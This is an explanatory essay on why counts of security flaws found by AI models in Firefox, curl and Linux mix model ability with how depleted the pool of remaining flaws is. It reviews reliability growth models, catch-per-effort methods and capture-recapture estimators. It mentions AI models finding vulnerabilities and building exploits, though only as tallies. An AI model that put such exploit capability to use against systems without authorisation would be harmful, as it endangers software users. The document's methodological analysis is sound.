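# Measuring AI capability when each discovery depletes the pool of remaining findings

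## What a count of discoveries measures

Companies that build AI models, and the programmers who maintain widely used software, publish counts of the security flaws that a model has found. Such a count depends on what earlier searches left behind as well as on the model's ability, because once someone has found and repaired a flaw, the next search cannot find it. Readers still tend to take the count as a score for the model alone. The same difficulty arises wherever each discovery leaves fewer to make, as with open problems in mathematics. Software flaws are the main case here because they have the richest records.

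AI models searched Mozilla's Firefox web browser for vulnerabilities several times in 2026. *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reported that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had found 22 in two weeks. In April, Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* reported 271 for a later Anthropic model, Claude Mythos Preview. In November, OpenAI announced 81 for its new security model, GPT-6 Cyber, according to The Hacker News' *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber After AI Helps Find 81 Firefox Flaws* (2026). If these counts were scores of AI capability, they would mean that capability rose twelvefold in a couple of months and then fell by more than two thirds.

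A result from curl, a program that transfers data over the internet, makes it harder to tell what a reader can infer about a model from any of these counts. In May 2026, curl's lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, received a report from a Mythos scan. After his team checked it, one confirmed vulnerability remained, as he recounts in *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability*. The same model is therefore credited with 271 discoveries in one program and 1 in another.

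### Flaws, fixes and identifiers

A vulnerability is a flaw that someone can exploit to break a system's security, for instance by reading secret data, altering it or shutting down a service. A bug is any error in a program, whether or not it affects security. A zero-day is a vulnerability that the software's maintainers do not yet know about. A patch is a code change that fixes a flaw.

Disclosed vulnerabilities usually get a Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) identifier, such as CVE-2026-6784. Authorised organisations, often the software's makers, assign these identifiers under the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026).

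Before language models, the main automatic way to search for software flaws was fuzzing, which means running a program on huge numbers of machine-generated inputs and watching for crashes. Every search method produces false positives, which are reports of things that turn out not to be flaws, and duplicates, which are reports of flaws already on the list.

The pool is the set of items that a search could find at a given moment, and a searcher is any person, tool or AI model that looks for them.

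### The factors of a count

Suppose someone could list every flaw in Firefox at a given time. Each flaw would have some chance of being found in a given search. This chance, called its detectability, depends on the searcher and on the effort, meaning the hours, tokens, money or attempts used. The sum of these chances is the number of flaws the searcher will find on average. Before a count is published, people check the reports and decide which of them describe the same flaw. The count can therefore change with the flaws present, the search effort, the checking or the merging of duplicates, even if the model stays the same.

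Most plainly, a count of discoveries depends on how many flaws are present. A searcher of fixed ability will report more from a large program that few have searched than from a small one that many have. Ben Asher and colleagues scanned nearly 6,000 files of Firefox code. The Mythos scan of curl covered 178,000 lines, and other AI tools had already prompted between two and three hundred fixes in the eight to ten months before it. New code also adds flaws to the pool, which is called replenishment, so a count may rise because programmers wrote more code that year. Stenberg says curl still merges bugs, even though it uses AI reviewers to screen proposed changes.

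How easy a flaw is to find depends on both the flaw and the searcher. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* describes a flaw in table layout that fuzzers missed for years, although a very small test file can trigger it. Fuzzers also do badly on flaws in the sandbox, the barrier that confines a web page's code, whereas AI models that reason about the source code cover that area much better. A team's count will therefore drop if it moves a fuzzer from code that suits the tool to the sandbox. Skilled searching can also find nothing. Mozilla's logs show that the models tried many times to escape the sandbox by a route that an earlier redesign of Firefox had closed.

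The count also depends on search effort. Opus 4.6 reported its first Firefox flaw after twenty minutes, and it produced fifty more crashing inputs while Anthropic's staff were validating and filing that flaw. The count of 22 came from a two-week search, and the same model would have found fewer in one afternoon.

The model's effect is harder to separate from that of the setup around it. In Mozilla's early experiments, models such as GPT-4 and Claude Sonnet 3.5 read risky code without running it and produced too many false positives for the method to scale. Mozilla's engineers later built a harness, which is software that gives a model instructions and tools. This one let the model write and run test cases to check suspected bugs. The engineers tuned it on Opus 4.6, spread the work over many machines with one target file each, and then swapped in Mythos Preview. They built the harness only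 after Anthropic had sent in its first batch of Opus findings, so the 22 and the 271 come from different models in different setups. Mozilla credits the change to both better models and better technique, but the two totals don't show how much each contributed.

OpenAI ran a better-controlled comparison on Linux. With the same testing system, GPT-6 Cyber developed working exploits for 948 vulnerabilities and the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol for 166, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber, New AI Model Designed To Detect Software Vulnerabilities* (2026). If the effort was also equal, most of the gap is due to the model. But the comparison measures skill at exploiting flaws, which is different from skill at discovering them.

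People then check the reports, and the count depends on the standard they apply. The Mythos report on curl listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. After a few hours of checking, Stenberg's team rejected three as false positives, because curl's documentation already described the behaviour, and classed a fourth as an ordinary bug. Anthropic's Firefox search led to 112 reports to Mozilla, of which 22 counted as vulnerabilities. Mozilla rates a flaw as high severity from its crash symptoms, without building an attack to test it, and assumes that any such flaw could be exploited with enough effort. A project that required a working attack would have reached a lower total from the same reports.

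### Counting the same flaw twice

The rule for duplicates can change a count by a factor of thousands. In an experiment reported in *Evaluating Fuzz Testing* (2018), researchers ran two fuzzers, AFL and AFLFast, on an old version of a small program called cxxfilt and collected 57,142 crashing inputs. AFL's own rule had marked each input as "unique" because it exercised a combination of code that was new in its run. To count the bugs that caused the crashes, the researchers built 812 successive versions of the program from its later history and ran every input on every version. When a patch stopped an input from crashing the program, they assigned that input to the bug the patch had fixed. Nearly all of the inputs came from nine bugs.

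A stricter common method, which groups crashes by the chain of function calls that led to them, gave 595. It also made the opposite error of combining different bugs. About 16 percent of its groups mixed inputs from different bugs, and one of the nine bugs had no group of its own, so the count would have missed it. The choice of rule even affected the comparison between the two fuzzers. AFLFast produced far more "unique" crashes than AFL (p = 10⁻¹⁰), but it found only slightly more actual bugs, and that difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.066). *FirmReBugger* (2026) describes the same errors in both directions for fuzzers that test firmware, the built-in software of devices.

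People's rules for counting also vary. The CVE Program advises asking whether two flaws can be fixed independently, and counting conditions that cause a vulnerability only in combination as a single vulnerability. Yet Mozilla groups bugs that its own staff find under "rollup" identifiers. CVE-2026-6784, the example above, covers 154 bugs. It and two other identifiers cover 316 bugs, including the 271 from Mythos, so someone who counted identifiers would record only three discoveries.

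The count also depends on which severity levels it includes. Mozilla rated as high severity 14 of Opus's 22 findings, 180 of Mythos's 271, and all 81 of GPT-6 Cyber's. Mythos therefore has a little over twice as many high-severity findings as GPT-6 Cyber, but more than three times as many findings overall.

### Why the remaining flaws are harder

Patching shrinks the pool of flaws, which is called depletion. Because searchers mostly find the easy flaws first, the remaining ones are also harder to find, on average, than those in the original pool.

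An invented example shows how much this can matter. A program has 100 flaws, half of them easy to find and half hard. A weaker searcher goes first and finds 80 percent of the easy flaws and 10 percent of the hard ones, and the maintainers patch everything it found. The patched program then goes to a stronger searcher, which finds 90 percent of the easy flaws present and 40 percent of the hard ones.

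| | Easy | Hard | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the pool at the start | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| Weaker searcher finds | 40 | 5 | 45 |
| Left after patching | 10 | 45 | 55 |
| Stronger searcher then finds | 9 | 18 | 27 |
| Stronger searcher would have found in the full pool | 45 | 20 | 65 |

The stronger searcher is better at finding both kinds of flaw, but it reports only 27, compared with the first searcher's 45. This is partly because fewer flaws were left to find. If the first search had removed 45 flaws at random, the stronger searcher would have found about 36 of the remaining 55. The further drop from 36 to 27 comes from selection, since the flaws left by the first search were harder to find than average. Correcting only for the size of the pool would therefore still underrate the stronger searcher.

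The cxxfilt experiment suggests that real pools can be at least this lopsided. Three of the nine bugs accounted for about 98 percent of the crashing inputs, while one bug accounted for ten inputs and another for two. Every run found the three most common bugs, and no run found more than five others. If the developers had patched those three and someone had repeated the experiment with the same fuzzer and the same 24 hours, a run that could have found as many as eight bugs would now find five at best, assuming that the patches left the other bugs as easy to trigger as before. Stenberg makes the same point about curl, saying that the first AI tools "had many more and easier bugs to find".

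How easy an error is to find depends on the searcher. Fuzzers had searched Firefox for years and had presumably found most of the errors that are easy for fuzzers to find, yet AI models still found errors that were fifteen and twenty years old. A searcher depletes the pool most for similar searchers. Only data on the finds that AI models share can settle whether one model is similar enough to another for this to matter.

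### Ability, remainder and benefit

People use discovery counts to answer three easily confused questions: how able the searcher is, how many items remain, and how much good the search did.

Ability is how much a searcher would find in a given pool with a given effort, so a count of discoveries is evidence of ability only to the extent that one knows the pool. Anthropic started with a known pool. Ben Asher and colleagues gave Opus 4.6 old versions of Firefox and asked it to find flaws that people had since discovered, and it reproduced a high percentage of them. But some of those flaws might have been in its training data, so the team turned to the current version, where any new find had to be a real discovery. This solved the problem of memory, but nobody knows how many flaws the current version contains, and each patch changes the test for the next model.

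A low count of discoveries doesn't show how many flaws remain, because the program may be nearly clean or the searcher may be missing flaws. Curl certainly had more to find, since researchers sent in further reports while Stenberg was still drafting his account of the scan. A high count doesn't show how many remain either. Mozilla's 271 patches left Firefox with 271 fewer flaws, but they also showed that the browser had contained far more than its earlier monthly totals of twenty or thirty fixes would suggest. Mozilla announced that "the defects are finite" and that defenders can finally find them all, and two weeks later its engineers wrote that they had not yet done so. Both statements can be true, but the count of 271 isn't enough to establish either.

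The benefit of a search depends on how severe the flaws are, whether patches reach users, and whether an attacker would otherwise have found the same flaws. A count of new discoveries leaves out some of this benefit. GPT-6 Cyber also identified 30 known Firefox issues as more severe than previously reported. This could well raise their priority for repair, but it doesn't add to the count of 81.

A flaw that many searchers could find is weak evidence of the finder's skill, but it may be the most urgent to patch because attackers could find it too. The first competent tool to scan a neglected program may therefore do more good than any later one, even if its finds are weak evidence of its ability. Stenberg saw no evidence that Mythos found flaws to a more advanced degree than earlier tools had. Those earlier tools did more for curl, measured by the number of fixes. But we can infer very little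 about ability from the comparison, because Mythos searched code that they had already helped to clean.

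## Models of a pool that runs down

To correct a discovery count for earlier searches, an evaluator needs to know roughly how many flaws those searches left behind. Software engineers have developed ways to estimate this since the early 1970s, to decide when to stop testing a program and release it. As developers repair the flaw behind each failure found in testing, failures become rarer. A software reliability growth model is a formula for how quickly they become rarer. Engineers fit the formula to the failures so far, then use the fitted curve to estimate how many flaws remain and how soon the next failure will come.

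### When every flaw is equally easy to find

Jelinski and Moranda (1972), in *Software reliability Research*, published one of the earliest of these models. Suppose a program starts with N flaws, the testers have found and repaired n of them, and each remaining flaw causes failures at the same rate φ. The program's failure rate is then

φ(N − n)

Besides equal flaws, the formula assumes that testers repair each flaw immediately and that no repair adds a new one. It also assumes that the waiting times between failures are independent, and that the chance of a failure in the next minute does not depend on how long the program has already run without one. Under these assumptions, the failure rate falls by the same amount with each repair. A pool of 100 flaws that each cause 0.1 failures a week produces 10 failures a week at the start and 5 a week when half the flaws are gone.

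Goel and Okumoto (1979), in *Time-Dependent Error-Detection Rate Model for Software Reliability and Other Performance Measures*, replaced the staircase with a smooth curve. In their model the expected number of failures by time t is

m(t) = a(1 − exp(−bt))

Here a is the number of failures that would eventually appear and b is the rate per flaw. The count rises steeply and levels off at a. The failure rate, ab·exp(−bt), falls by the same proportion each week. It depends only on elapsed time, whereas Jelinski and Moranda's rate drops each time someone repairs a flaw. Lyu (2002), in *Software Reliability Theory*, shows that the exponential curve is exact when all flaws are equally detectable, and a first approximation for any other finite pool. This helps explain why engineers have found the curve useful on programs that break its assumptions.

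Musa and Ackerman (1989), in *Quantifying Software Validation*, fitted the exponential curve to 98 failures from about 11 hours of processor time. They estimated that the program would produce 105 failures in all, about seven more than had already occurred, with 95 percent confidence limits of 101 and 115 on the total. Those limits allow for chance variation around the curve but not for the possibility that the curve has the wrong shape.

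### When some flaws are much easier than others

It probably does have the wrong shape for most programs. *Software reliability* describes an experiment in which researchers ran a program repeatedly on independently generated inputs to estimate each error's failure rate. The rates varied so widely that the researchers considered many of the popular models invalid. The logarithm of the program's failure rate also fell in nearly a straight line as they corrected errors, so each correction removed roughly the same percentage of the current failure rate.

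Musa and Okumoto (1984), in *A Logarithmic Poisson Execution Time Model for Software Reliability Measurement*, built a model on this pattern. If λ is the failure rate at the start and each repair lowers the current rate by a proportion of about θ, the expected number of failures by time t is

(1/θ) ln(1 + λθt)

With θ at 0.02, each repair cuts the failure rate by about 2 percent, so early repairs remove far more failures than late ones. The rate at time t is λ/(1 + λθt), which gets close to 1/(θt) as t grows. The logarithmic curve never levels off as the exponential one does, so it has no finite total. Musa and Ackerman recommend it for programs whose users exercise some functions much more than others.

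Littlewood (1981), in *Stochastic Reliability-Growth*, kept a finite pool but let the flaws differ. The flaws that cause the most failures tend to appear first, so fixing them early improves the program more than later fixes do. In the version set out by Barendregt and van Pul (1995), in *On the estimation of the parameters for the Littlewood model*, the flaws' individual rates follow a gamma distribution, a flexible family of curves for positive quantities. The program's failure rate at time t is then

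α(N − n)/(β + t)

where α and β describe how the individual rates are distributed. The rate falls for two reasons: N − n shrinks as testers remove flaws, and α/(β + t), the average detectability of the flaws that have survived until t, shrinks as well. Take α = 1 and β = 10 weeks. After ten weeks the testers can expect to have found half the flaws, and the survivors are on average half as detectable as the original pool, so the failure rate is down to a quarter. Jelinski and Moranda's formula would put it at half.

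Littlewood's model includes some of the others as limiting cases. If all flaws have the same rate, it becomes Jelinski and Moranda's. If the pool grows without limit while the flaws become correspondingly harder to find, the failure rate takes the same form as Musa and Okumoto's. The model has fitted some real data better than competing models, although Barendregt and van Pul call the choice of gamma distribution rather ad hoc. It is also awkward to fit, because the equations for its three unknowns can have several solutions and a computer may return the wrong pool size.

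### A failure rate that falls as 1/t

In large programs the failure rate often falls much more slowly than the exponential curve implies. After t tests it is roughly k/t for some constant k, a pattern that Adams first measured in the bug history of IBM's mainframe operating systems. *Murphy’s law, the fitness of evolving species* (Brady, Anderson and Ball, 1999) explains how a large number of flaws of very unequal size could produce this pattern.

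The argument starts with a single flaw that makes a share E of random tests fail. The flaw survives t tests with probability exp(−Et), so its expected contribution to the failure rate at that point is E·exp(−Et). Testers have almost certainly found the flaw already if E is much larger than 1/t, and if E is much smaller, the flaw is probably still there but hardly ever causes a failure. Most failures after t tests therefore come from flaws with E near 1/t. A flaw's expected contribution peaks at about 0.37/t, when E is exactly 1/t, so a program that began with N flaws can't have an expected failure rate above 0.37N/t, whatever the mix of easy and hard ones.

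This is an upper limit, and the rate stays close to k/t only if the flaws' failure rates span many orders of magnitude, with about as many flaws between one failure in 1,000 tests and one in 10,000 as between one in 10,000 and one in 100,000. Brady and colleagues argue that this holds in large systems once the number of tests is well above the initial number of flaws, and until it approaches the number of possible inputs. Adams's tables show the same pattern for the harder flaws but proportionally fewer easy ones.

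Suppose a program has 20 flaws in each such tenfold band. Testers find about 20 flaws between the 1,000th and 10,000th tests, and about 20 more between the 10,000th and 100,000th, which takes ten times as many tests. At the 10,000th test the failure rate is a tenth of what it was at the 1,000th, but the next tenfold increase in testing will reveal as many flaws as the last one did. A tester who believed in the exponential curve would wrongly infer from the lower failure rate that the pool had also shrunk to a tenth of its earlier size. Nobody can tell from the record how many bands remain, because their flaws have caused almost no failures yet. This makes it hard to judge whether a search is nearly finished.

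Brady and colleagues add that, in their own experience of software development, a debugging team improves a program rapidly and then reaches diminishing returns, but a new tester who takes over often finds several important bugs quite quickly. The first team had depleted only the flaws that its own tests could reach, as fuzzers presumably had in Firefox.

The evidence for 1/t is weaker for vulnerabilities than for failures in general. *Vulnerability Discovery & Software Security* (Ozment, 2007) reports that Omar Alhazmi and Yashwant Malaiya of Colorado State University could not fit the model to vulnerability records for Windows 95, Windows XP or Red Hat Linux 6.2. But the 1/t argument concerns the number of tests, and these records contain only calendar dates, so the poor fit could come from uneven searching as easily as from the flaws themselves.

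### Early counts fix only a product

Every model with a finite pool contains both a pool size and a detectability, and an early record can't separate them. At the start of testing n is zero, so Jelinski and Moranda's failure rate is φN. A pool of 100 flaws with a rate of 0.1 a week each and a pool of 1,000 flaws with a rate of 0.01 a week each both begin at 10 failures a week. After two weeks the expected totals are 18 and 20, a difference well within chance variation. The pools can be told apart only later, when discoveries from the smaller one have slowed and the expected totals are 63 and 95 after ten weeks. Statisticians call this an identification problem, because different values of the unknowns fit the data equally well.

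Littlewood and Sofer, in *A Bayesian Modification to the Jelinski-Moranda Software Reliability Growth Model*, use a graph to explain why the total number of flaws, N, is hard to estimate. On a graph of failure rate against the number of flaws repaired, Jelinski and Moranda's model is a straight line from φN on the vertical axis to N on the horizontal axis. The data all lie towards the left, so they give a good estimate of where the line starts. Finding N means extending the line to the horizontal axis, and a small error in the slope moves the crossing point a long way.

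Littlewood and Sofer take their examples from failure records collected by John Musa at Bell Labs. In one record, from the 25th failure onwards, the best estimate of N equalled the number of flaws already found, which implied that none remained, but the program kept failing. In another, the same thing happened between the 76th and 99th failures. In a third, the best estimate of N was infinite for the first 150 failures because the failures weren't becoming rarer. Earlier work had shown that such estimates are trustworthy only near the end of debugging, but Littlewood and Sofer point out that a tester would never know that the end was near. Their own Bayesian version, which starts from a range of plausible values for the initial rate and the step size, predicted reliability better on every data set they tried, though it still has to extrapolate the same linear trend.

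Even a fairly long record may not show which kind of curve to extend. The following invented figures come from an exponential curve and a logarithmic curve that both start at 10 discoveries a week and meet again at week 10.

| Week | Exponential curve, total found | Logarithmic curve, total found |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 18 | 18 |
| 5 | 39 | 38 |
| 10 | 63 | 63 |
| 20 | 86 | 97 |
| 50 | 99 | 151 |
| 100 | 100 | 198 |

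A researcher with ten weeks of data has no good reason to prefer either curve, even though one implies that 37 flaws remain and the other implies that they never run out. According to Lyu, the statistician Miller showed in 1986 that researchers cannot use a single history of failures to distinguish between different types of assumption about how detectability varies from flaw to flaw.

The same ambiguity appeared as soon as people used these models for security. Rescorla's *Is finding security holes a good idea?* uses Goel and Okumoto's curve as the simplest model in which vulnerability discovery slows down. Only a falling rate implies a finite pool, because a constant rate projects an effectively infinite number of vulnerabilities. Rescorla could not rule out that the rate for any given program was constant over long periods.

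Reliability engineers can keep the tester the same, or nearly so, and treat any slowdown in discoveries as information about the pool. Someone evaluating AI models wants to hold the pool constant and measure the searcher, but in ordinary use both change together. If a new model finds half as many flaws as its predecessor, the lower count reflects the product of ability and pool size. To isolate ability, the evaluator needs a separate estimate of the pool, based for example on the overlap between independent searchers' findings or the record of how the older tool's finds declined.

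### Catch per unit of effort

Ecologists have a method for using declining catches. In 1939 P. H. Leslie and D. H. S. Davis published a way to estimate the number of rats in an area from successive trappings, and fisheries scientists later used it to estimate fish stocks. They divide each catch by the effort spent on it and compare the result with the total caught before:

catch per unit of effort = q(N − catch so far)

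N is the original population, and q is the share of the remaining animals that one unit of effort catches. The formula is Jelinski and Moranda's with effort in place of time. On a graph of catch per unit of effort against catch so far, the points should fall on a straight line with slope −q that meets the horizontal axis at N.

Suppose an old tool searches a program three times with equal effort, the maintainers patch everything after each search, and the tool finds 40, 24 and 14.4 flaws. (The fraction keeps the arithmetic exact.) Removing the first 40 flaws lowered the second catch by 16, or 0.4 per flaw removed. Removing the next 24 lowered the third catch by 9.6, again 0.4 per flaw. So q is 0.4, and the original pool, N, is 40 / 0.4 = 100. Now suppose a new tool has a q of 0.6.

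| Search | Flaws present | Flaws found |
|---|---|---|
| Old tool, search 1 | 100 | 40 |
| Old tool, search 2 | 60 | 24 |
| Old tool, search 3 | 36 | 14.4 |
| New tool, search 4 | 21.6 | 13.0 |
| Old tool, if it had made search 4 | 21.6 | 8.6 |

The new tool is 1.5 times as good as the old one, yet it finds fewer flaws than the old tool did in any of its searches. An evaluator who knows that 21.6 flaws were left can divide the new tool's 13 findings by 21.6 and get the correct value of 0.6. The evaluator could also divide 13 by the 8.6 flaws that the old tool would have found in the same code, which gives a ratio of 1.5 regardless of the pool's size.

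Real catches vary by chance, which can throw off the calculation. The same old tool, used on the same pool, could easily catch 37, 26 and 17 flaws. The best straight line through those catches gives a q of 0.32 and an N of 118, which implies that 38 flaws remain when there are really 20. The new tool would find about 12 of those 20. The evaluator would divide 12 by 38, get 0.32, and conclude that the new tool was as good as the old one.

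### What vulnerability data do to the assumptions

The fisheries calculation assumes that every flaw is equally easy to find, that each discovery is independent of the others, that someone has measured the effort, and that the tool and the code stay the same throughout. None of these assumptions holds for vulnerability records.

Unequal difficulty can make the estimate badly wrong even without random variation. The pool in the earlier example has 50 easy flaws and 50 hard ones. If each search finds 80 percent of the remaining easy flaws and 10 percent of the remaining hard ones, three searches yield 45, 12.5 and about 5.7 flaws. The best-fitting straight line puts the original pool at 64, which implies that just over one flaw remains. The actual number is 37, nearly all of them hard. The stronger searcher from that example, which finds 90 percent of easy flaws and 40 percent of hard ones,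 would then find 15 more. Unequal difficulty could therefore account for some of the false perfection in Musa's records.

Discoveries also come in clusters. When someone finds a vulnerability, other people look for the same mistake elsewhere in the program, and a developer who miscalculated the size of one buffer may well have done so in several places. Ozment tested for clustering in eight years of records for the operating system OpenBSD. Even after merging 32 clearly related vulnerabilities into 14 "detection events", Ozment found that several types of flaw turned up in runs more often than they would if discoveries were independent. None of seven standard reliability models fitted the separate vulnerabilities, but two fitted the detection events, though not Jelinski and Moranda's. Those two had not fitted an earlier version of the data with seven fewer events, while Musa's logarithmic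 model had. If seven events can change which model fits, a good fit is weak evidence about the pool.

Clusters of similar findings distort the fisheries estimate in both directions. If a lucky find leads to ten similar ones late in the series, the catch hardly declines and the pool looks huge. If the cluster comes early, the drop afterwards looks like depletion and the pool looks smaller than it is.

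Effort is the hardest quantity to recover from public records. Reliability engineers prefer to measure time by how long the processor spends running the program, since software that nobody runs never fails. Lyu cites substantial evidence that this gives better predictions than calendar time. No comparable measure exists for vulnerabilities. Many finders work outside the company that makes the software, and Ozment knew of no database that recorded how many people had searched, for how long or with what skill. Alhazmi and Malaiya used the number of installed copies as a substitute, but there is no evidence that searching rises in proportion to use. Finders may go to whatever program is in the news, so a drop in discoveries can mean that they have moved on. Effort could be easier to measure for AI searches, because a company can log the tokens and money each one uses, but outsiders can use the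 logs only if the company publishes them.

A change of tool partway through the record causes a different error. In the fisheries example, if the new tool had replaced the old one after two searches instead of three, the catches would have been 40, 24 and 21.6. An evaluator who didn't know about the change would fit a line through them and estimate a pool of 130 instead of 100, because the better tool's extra finds make the decline look slower. Ozment suggests that short bursts of discoveries in vulnerability records may have a similar cause, when a new technique exposes flaws that earlier ones couldn't reach. The Firefox record for 2026 contains at least one change of tool, from Opus to Mythos.

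Most of the models assume a fixed program, but code changes and can gain new flaws, so the pool may show no decline even if each search is thorough. Most studies took their data from the US National Vulnerability Database. Its entries often list only the current versions that a flaw affects, because finders and vendors rarely test old ones. An old version may therefore seem to have run out of flaws when people have only stopped checking it. The database's dates can also be more than a year late, because some vendors work on a vulnerability for that long before they make it public.

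### How well the models have predicted later counts

A curve that fits past discoveries may still predict badly. According to Ozment, Rescorla fitted both a straight line and Goel and Okumoto's exponential to the Red Hat Linux 6.2 data, although the two have opposite implications for whether the pool is running down. Neither curve fitted the records for Windows NT 4, Solaris 2.5.1 or FreeBSD 4.0.

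Alhazmi and Malaiya ran some of the few tests of how well these models predict. They proposed an S-shaped curve for vulnerabilities, in which discoveries come slowly while finders learn a new program, then at a steady pace, and then slowly again once the easy flaws are gone and users have moved to a newer version. They also tried a constrained form, which uses the number of vulnerabilities per line of code in earlier releases to discard extreme estimates. Their baseline was a straight line, which assumes a constant discovery rate. At regular points in each record, they fitted the models to the data so far and predicted the final count. The table gives the average error as a percentage of the number of vulnerabilities known at the end.

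| Software | Straight line | S-shaped curve | Constrained S-shaped curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Windows 98 | 29.1 | 43.8 | 20.1 |
| Windows 2000 | 4.6 | 29.2 | 16.8 |
| Red Hat Linux 7.1 | 19.2 | 37.9 | 15.4 |
| Apache 1 | 29.9 | 52.5 | 29.8 |
| Apache 2 | 8.2 | 25.2 | 16.3 |
| IIS 4 | 60.0 | 20.3 | 18.9 |
| IIS 5 | 47.0 | 17.4 | 17.4 |

Apache and IIS are web servers. The constrained curve did best, or tied for best, on five of the seven programs, but never with an average error below 15 percent. The straight line, which assumes no depletion, gave the most accurate predictions in the table, for Windows 2000 and Apache 2. Alhazmi and Malaiya argue that a straight line suits programs whose easy flaws have not yet run out. That is plausible, but a forecaster would need to know in advance which programs those are.

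Both S-shaped models predicted too few vulnerabilities, on average, for six of the seven programs, so they tended to underestimate how much of a pool remained. The final counts include only vulnerabilities found by the end of the study, so a 15 percent error in predicting those counts is a low estimate of the error in N.

An error of that size in N would be serious for a comparison between AI models, because the number of flaws left is the small difference between two larger numbers. In the fisheries example, the old tool had removed 78.4 of 100 flaws. An evaluator who overestimated the pool by 15 percent would think 37 flaws were left instead of 21.6, and would rate the new tool at 0.35 instead of 0.6. An evaluator who underestimated it by 15 percent would think fewer than seven were left, but the new tool would find 13.

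## Estimating what remains from overlap between searchers

An evaluator can estimate the size of a pool without waiting for discoveries to slow down, by having two searchers work on the same code and counting the flaws that both find. Ecologists use this method, called capture-recapture, to estimate animal populations. They catch, mark and release some animals, then check how many in a second catch carry a mark. If most do, the population is probably small.

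### Two searchers and one pool

Suppose a pool contains N flaws. Searcher A finds n1 of them, searcher B finds n2, and m flaws are on both lists. B has then found a share m/n1 of A's flaws. If A's flaws are no easier or harder for B than the rest, B should have found about the same share of the whole pool, so m/n1 is roughly n2/N. Rearranging gives

N = n1 × n2 / m

Suppose searcher A finds 40 flaws, searcher B finds 30, and 12 are on both lists. B found 30 percent of A's flaws, so B's 30 flaws should be about 30 percent of the original pool, which gives a pool of about 100. Together, A and B found 58 different flaws, so about 42 remain.

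The same three numbers also measure each searcher's ability, because each list serves as a test for the other searcher. B found 30 percent of the flaws A found, and A found 40 percent of the flaws B found. Two overlapping lists make it possible to estimate pool size and detectability separately, while a single record of early discoveries gives only their product.

The estimate is sensitive to chance when the overlap, m, is small. If the pool holds 100 flaws and the searchers find 40 and 30 of them at random, the overlap will be between 8 and 16 about 95 percent of the time. An overlap of 8 gives an estimated pool of 150 with 88 flaws left, and an overlap of 16 gives an estimated pool of 75 with 21 left. With no overlap, the formula gives no upper limit on the pool.

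### Why the overlap can be too high or too low

Searchers tend to find the same easy flaws, which makes the overlap too large and the estimate of the pool too small. If both searchers work on the full pool of 50 easy and 50 hard flaws from the earlier examples, with no patching in between, the weaker one finds 45 flaws and the stronger one 65. Both find the same 36 easy flaws (80 percent of 90 percent of 50) and 2 hard ones. The formula gives a pool of 45 × 65 / 38, or about 77 flaws. Since the two lists already contain 72 different flaws, the evaluator would conclude that 5 remain, when the true number is 28.

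The ability estimates are too high for the same reason. The stronger searcher found 38 of the weaker one's 45 flaws, or 84 percent, but only 65 percent of the whole pool. The ratio of the two searchers' abilities, 65 to 45, is still correct whatever the overlap, because both searched the same 100 flaws.

Patching has the opposite effect. If maintainers fix all of A's finds before B starts, B can't repeat any of them, and the formula gives an infinite pool. Fixing only some of them still inflates the estimate. If maintainers fix 20 of A's 40 finds in the earlier pool of 100 equally easy flaws, B then finds 30 percent of the remaining 80, which is 24, and 6 of these are on A's list. The formula now gives 40 × 24 / 6, or 160.

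An evaluator who knows the dates of the fixes can correct this by counting only the flaws A found that were still in the code when B searched. That gives 20 × 24 / 6, or 80, for the pool B searched. Adding back the 20 fixed flaws gives 100. Searching an old, unpatched copy avoids the problem, but both searchers would still tend to find the same easy flaws.

Searchers with different strengths also overlap too little. Suppose one tool finds 60 percent of the flaws in half the pool and 10 percent in the other half, and a second tool has the reverse pattern. Each finds 35 flaws and they share only 6, so the formula gives 204 for a pool of 100. This could easily happen with a fuzzer and an AI model. In general, the estimate is too low if flaws that are easy for one searcher tend to be easy for the other, and too high if they tend to be hard for the other. The overlap alone doesn't show which is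 happening.

### What a searcher's own repeats reveal

One searcher can supply the overlap if it searches many times. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) applies this idea to fuzzing by treating it as an ecological survey. Each generated input is like a sampled animal, and what it reveals about the program, such as a path through the code or a bug, is the animal's species. If a fuzzer keeps finding species it has already found, it has probably found most of those it can reach.

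The chance that the next input reveals something new has a simple estimate, which I. J. Good and Alan Turing developed during their wartime work on the Enigma codes:

f1 / n

Here n is the number of inputs so far and f1 is the number of species that exactly one input has revealed. Of the n inputs, f1 revealed a species that none of the others did. The next input is in much the same position as any of those n, so its chance of revealing a new species is about f1/n.

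Böhme ran the fuzzer AFL for a week on libjpeg-turbo, a library that reads JPEG images. After 12 hours, AFL had generated 63.6 million inputs, and 447 paths had come up exactly once. The estimated chance of a new path was therefore about 7 in a million per input, or one new path every minute and a half. After 24 hours and 124.8 million inputs, only 95 paths had come up exactly once, and the expected wait had grown to 15 minutes. The time since the last discovery, which AFL displays, would have been a misleading guide. It was 18 minutes at the first check and 31 seconds at the second, although new paths had become about ten times rarer.

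The number of unseen species is harder to estimate than the chance of meeting one. The statistician Anne Chao derived a lower bound, known as Chao1, that also uses f2, the number of species seen exactly twice:

total ≥ species seen + f1² / (2 × f2)

If every species turns up λ times on average, the numbers of species seen zero times, once and twice are in the proportions 1 : λ : λ²/2. Squaring the second number and dividing by twice the third gives the first, so the formula recovers the number of unseen species exactly. When some species are rarer than others, the formula gives only a lower bound because the true number of unseen species is larger.

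Chao1 gives a lower bound only on average, so a single estimate can be too high. At 12 hours AFL had found 4,944 paths, 70 of them twice, and Chao1 estimated a total of about 6,370. At 24 hours the estimate was about 5,200. By the end of the week AFL had found 5,392 paths and the estimate was 5,408. The 12-hour estimate had been nearly a fifth too high, and the 24-hour estimate had been too low.

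### Repeated runs of an AI model

An input usually follows one path, but one run of an AI model over a program can report many flaws. A version of the bound called Chao2 handles this by counting runs instead of inputs. It estimates the number of unseen flaws as Q1²/(2 × Q2), where Q1 is the number of flaws that appeared in exactly one run and Q2 is the number that appeared in exactly two. With only k runs, this estimate should be multiplied by (k − 1)/k. For two runs that find equally many flaws, adding the corrected estimate to the number of distinct flaws already found gives the same total as n1 × n2 / m.

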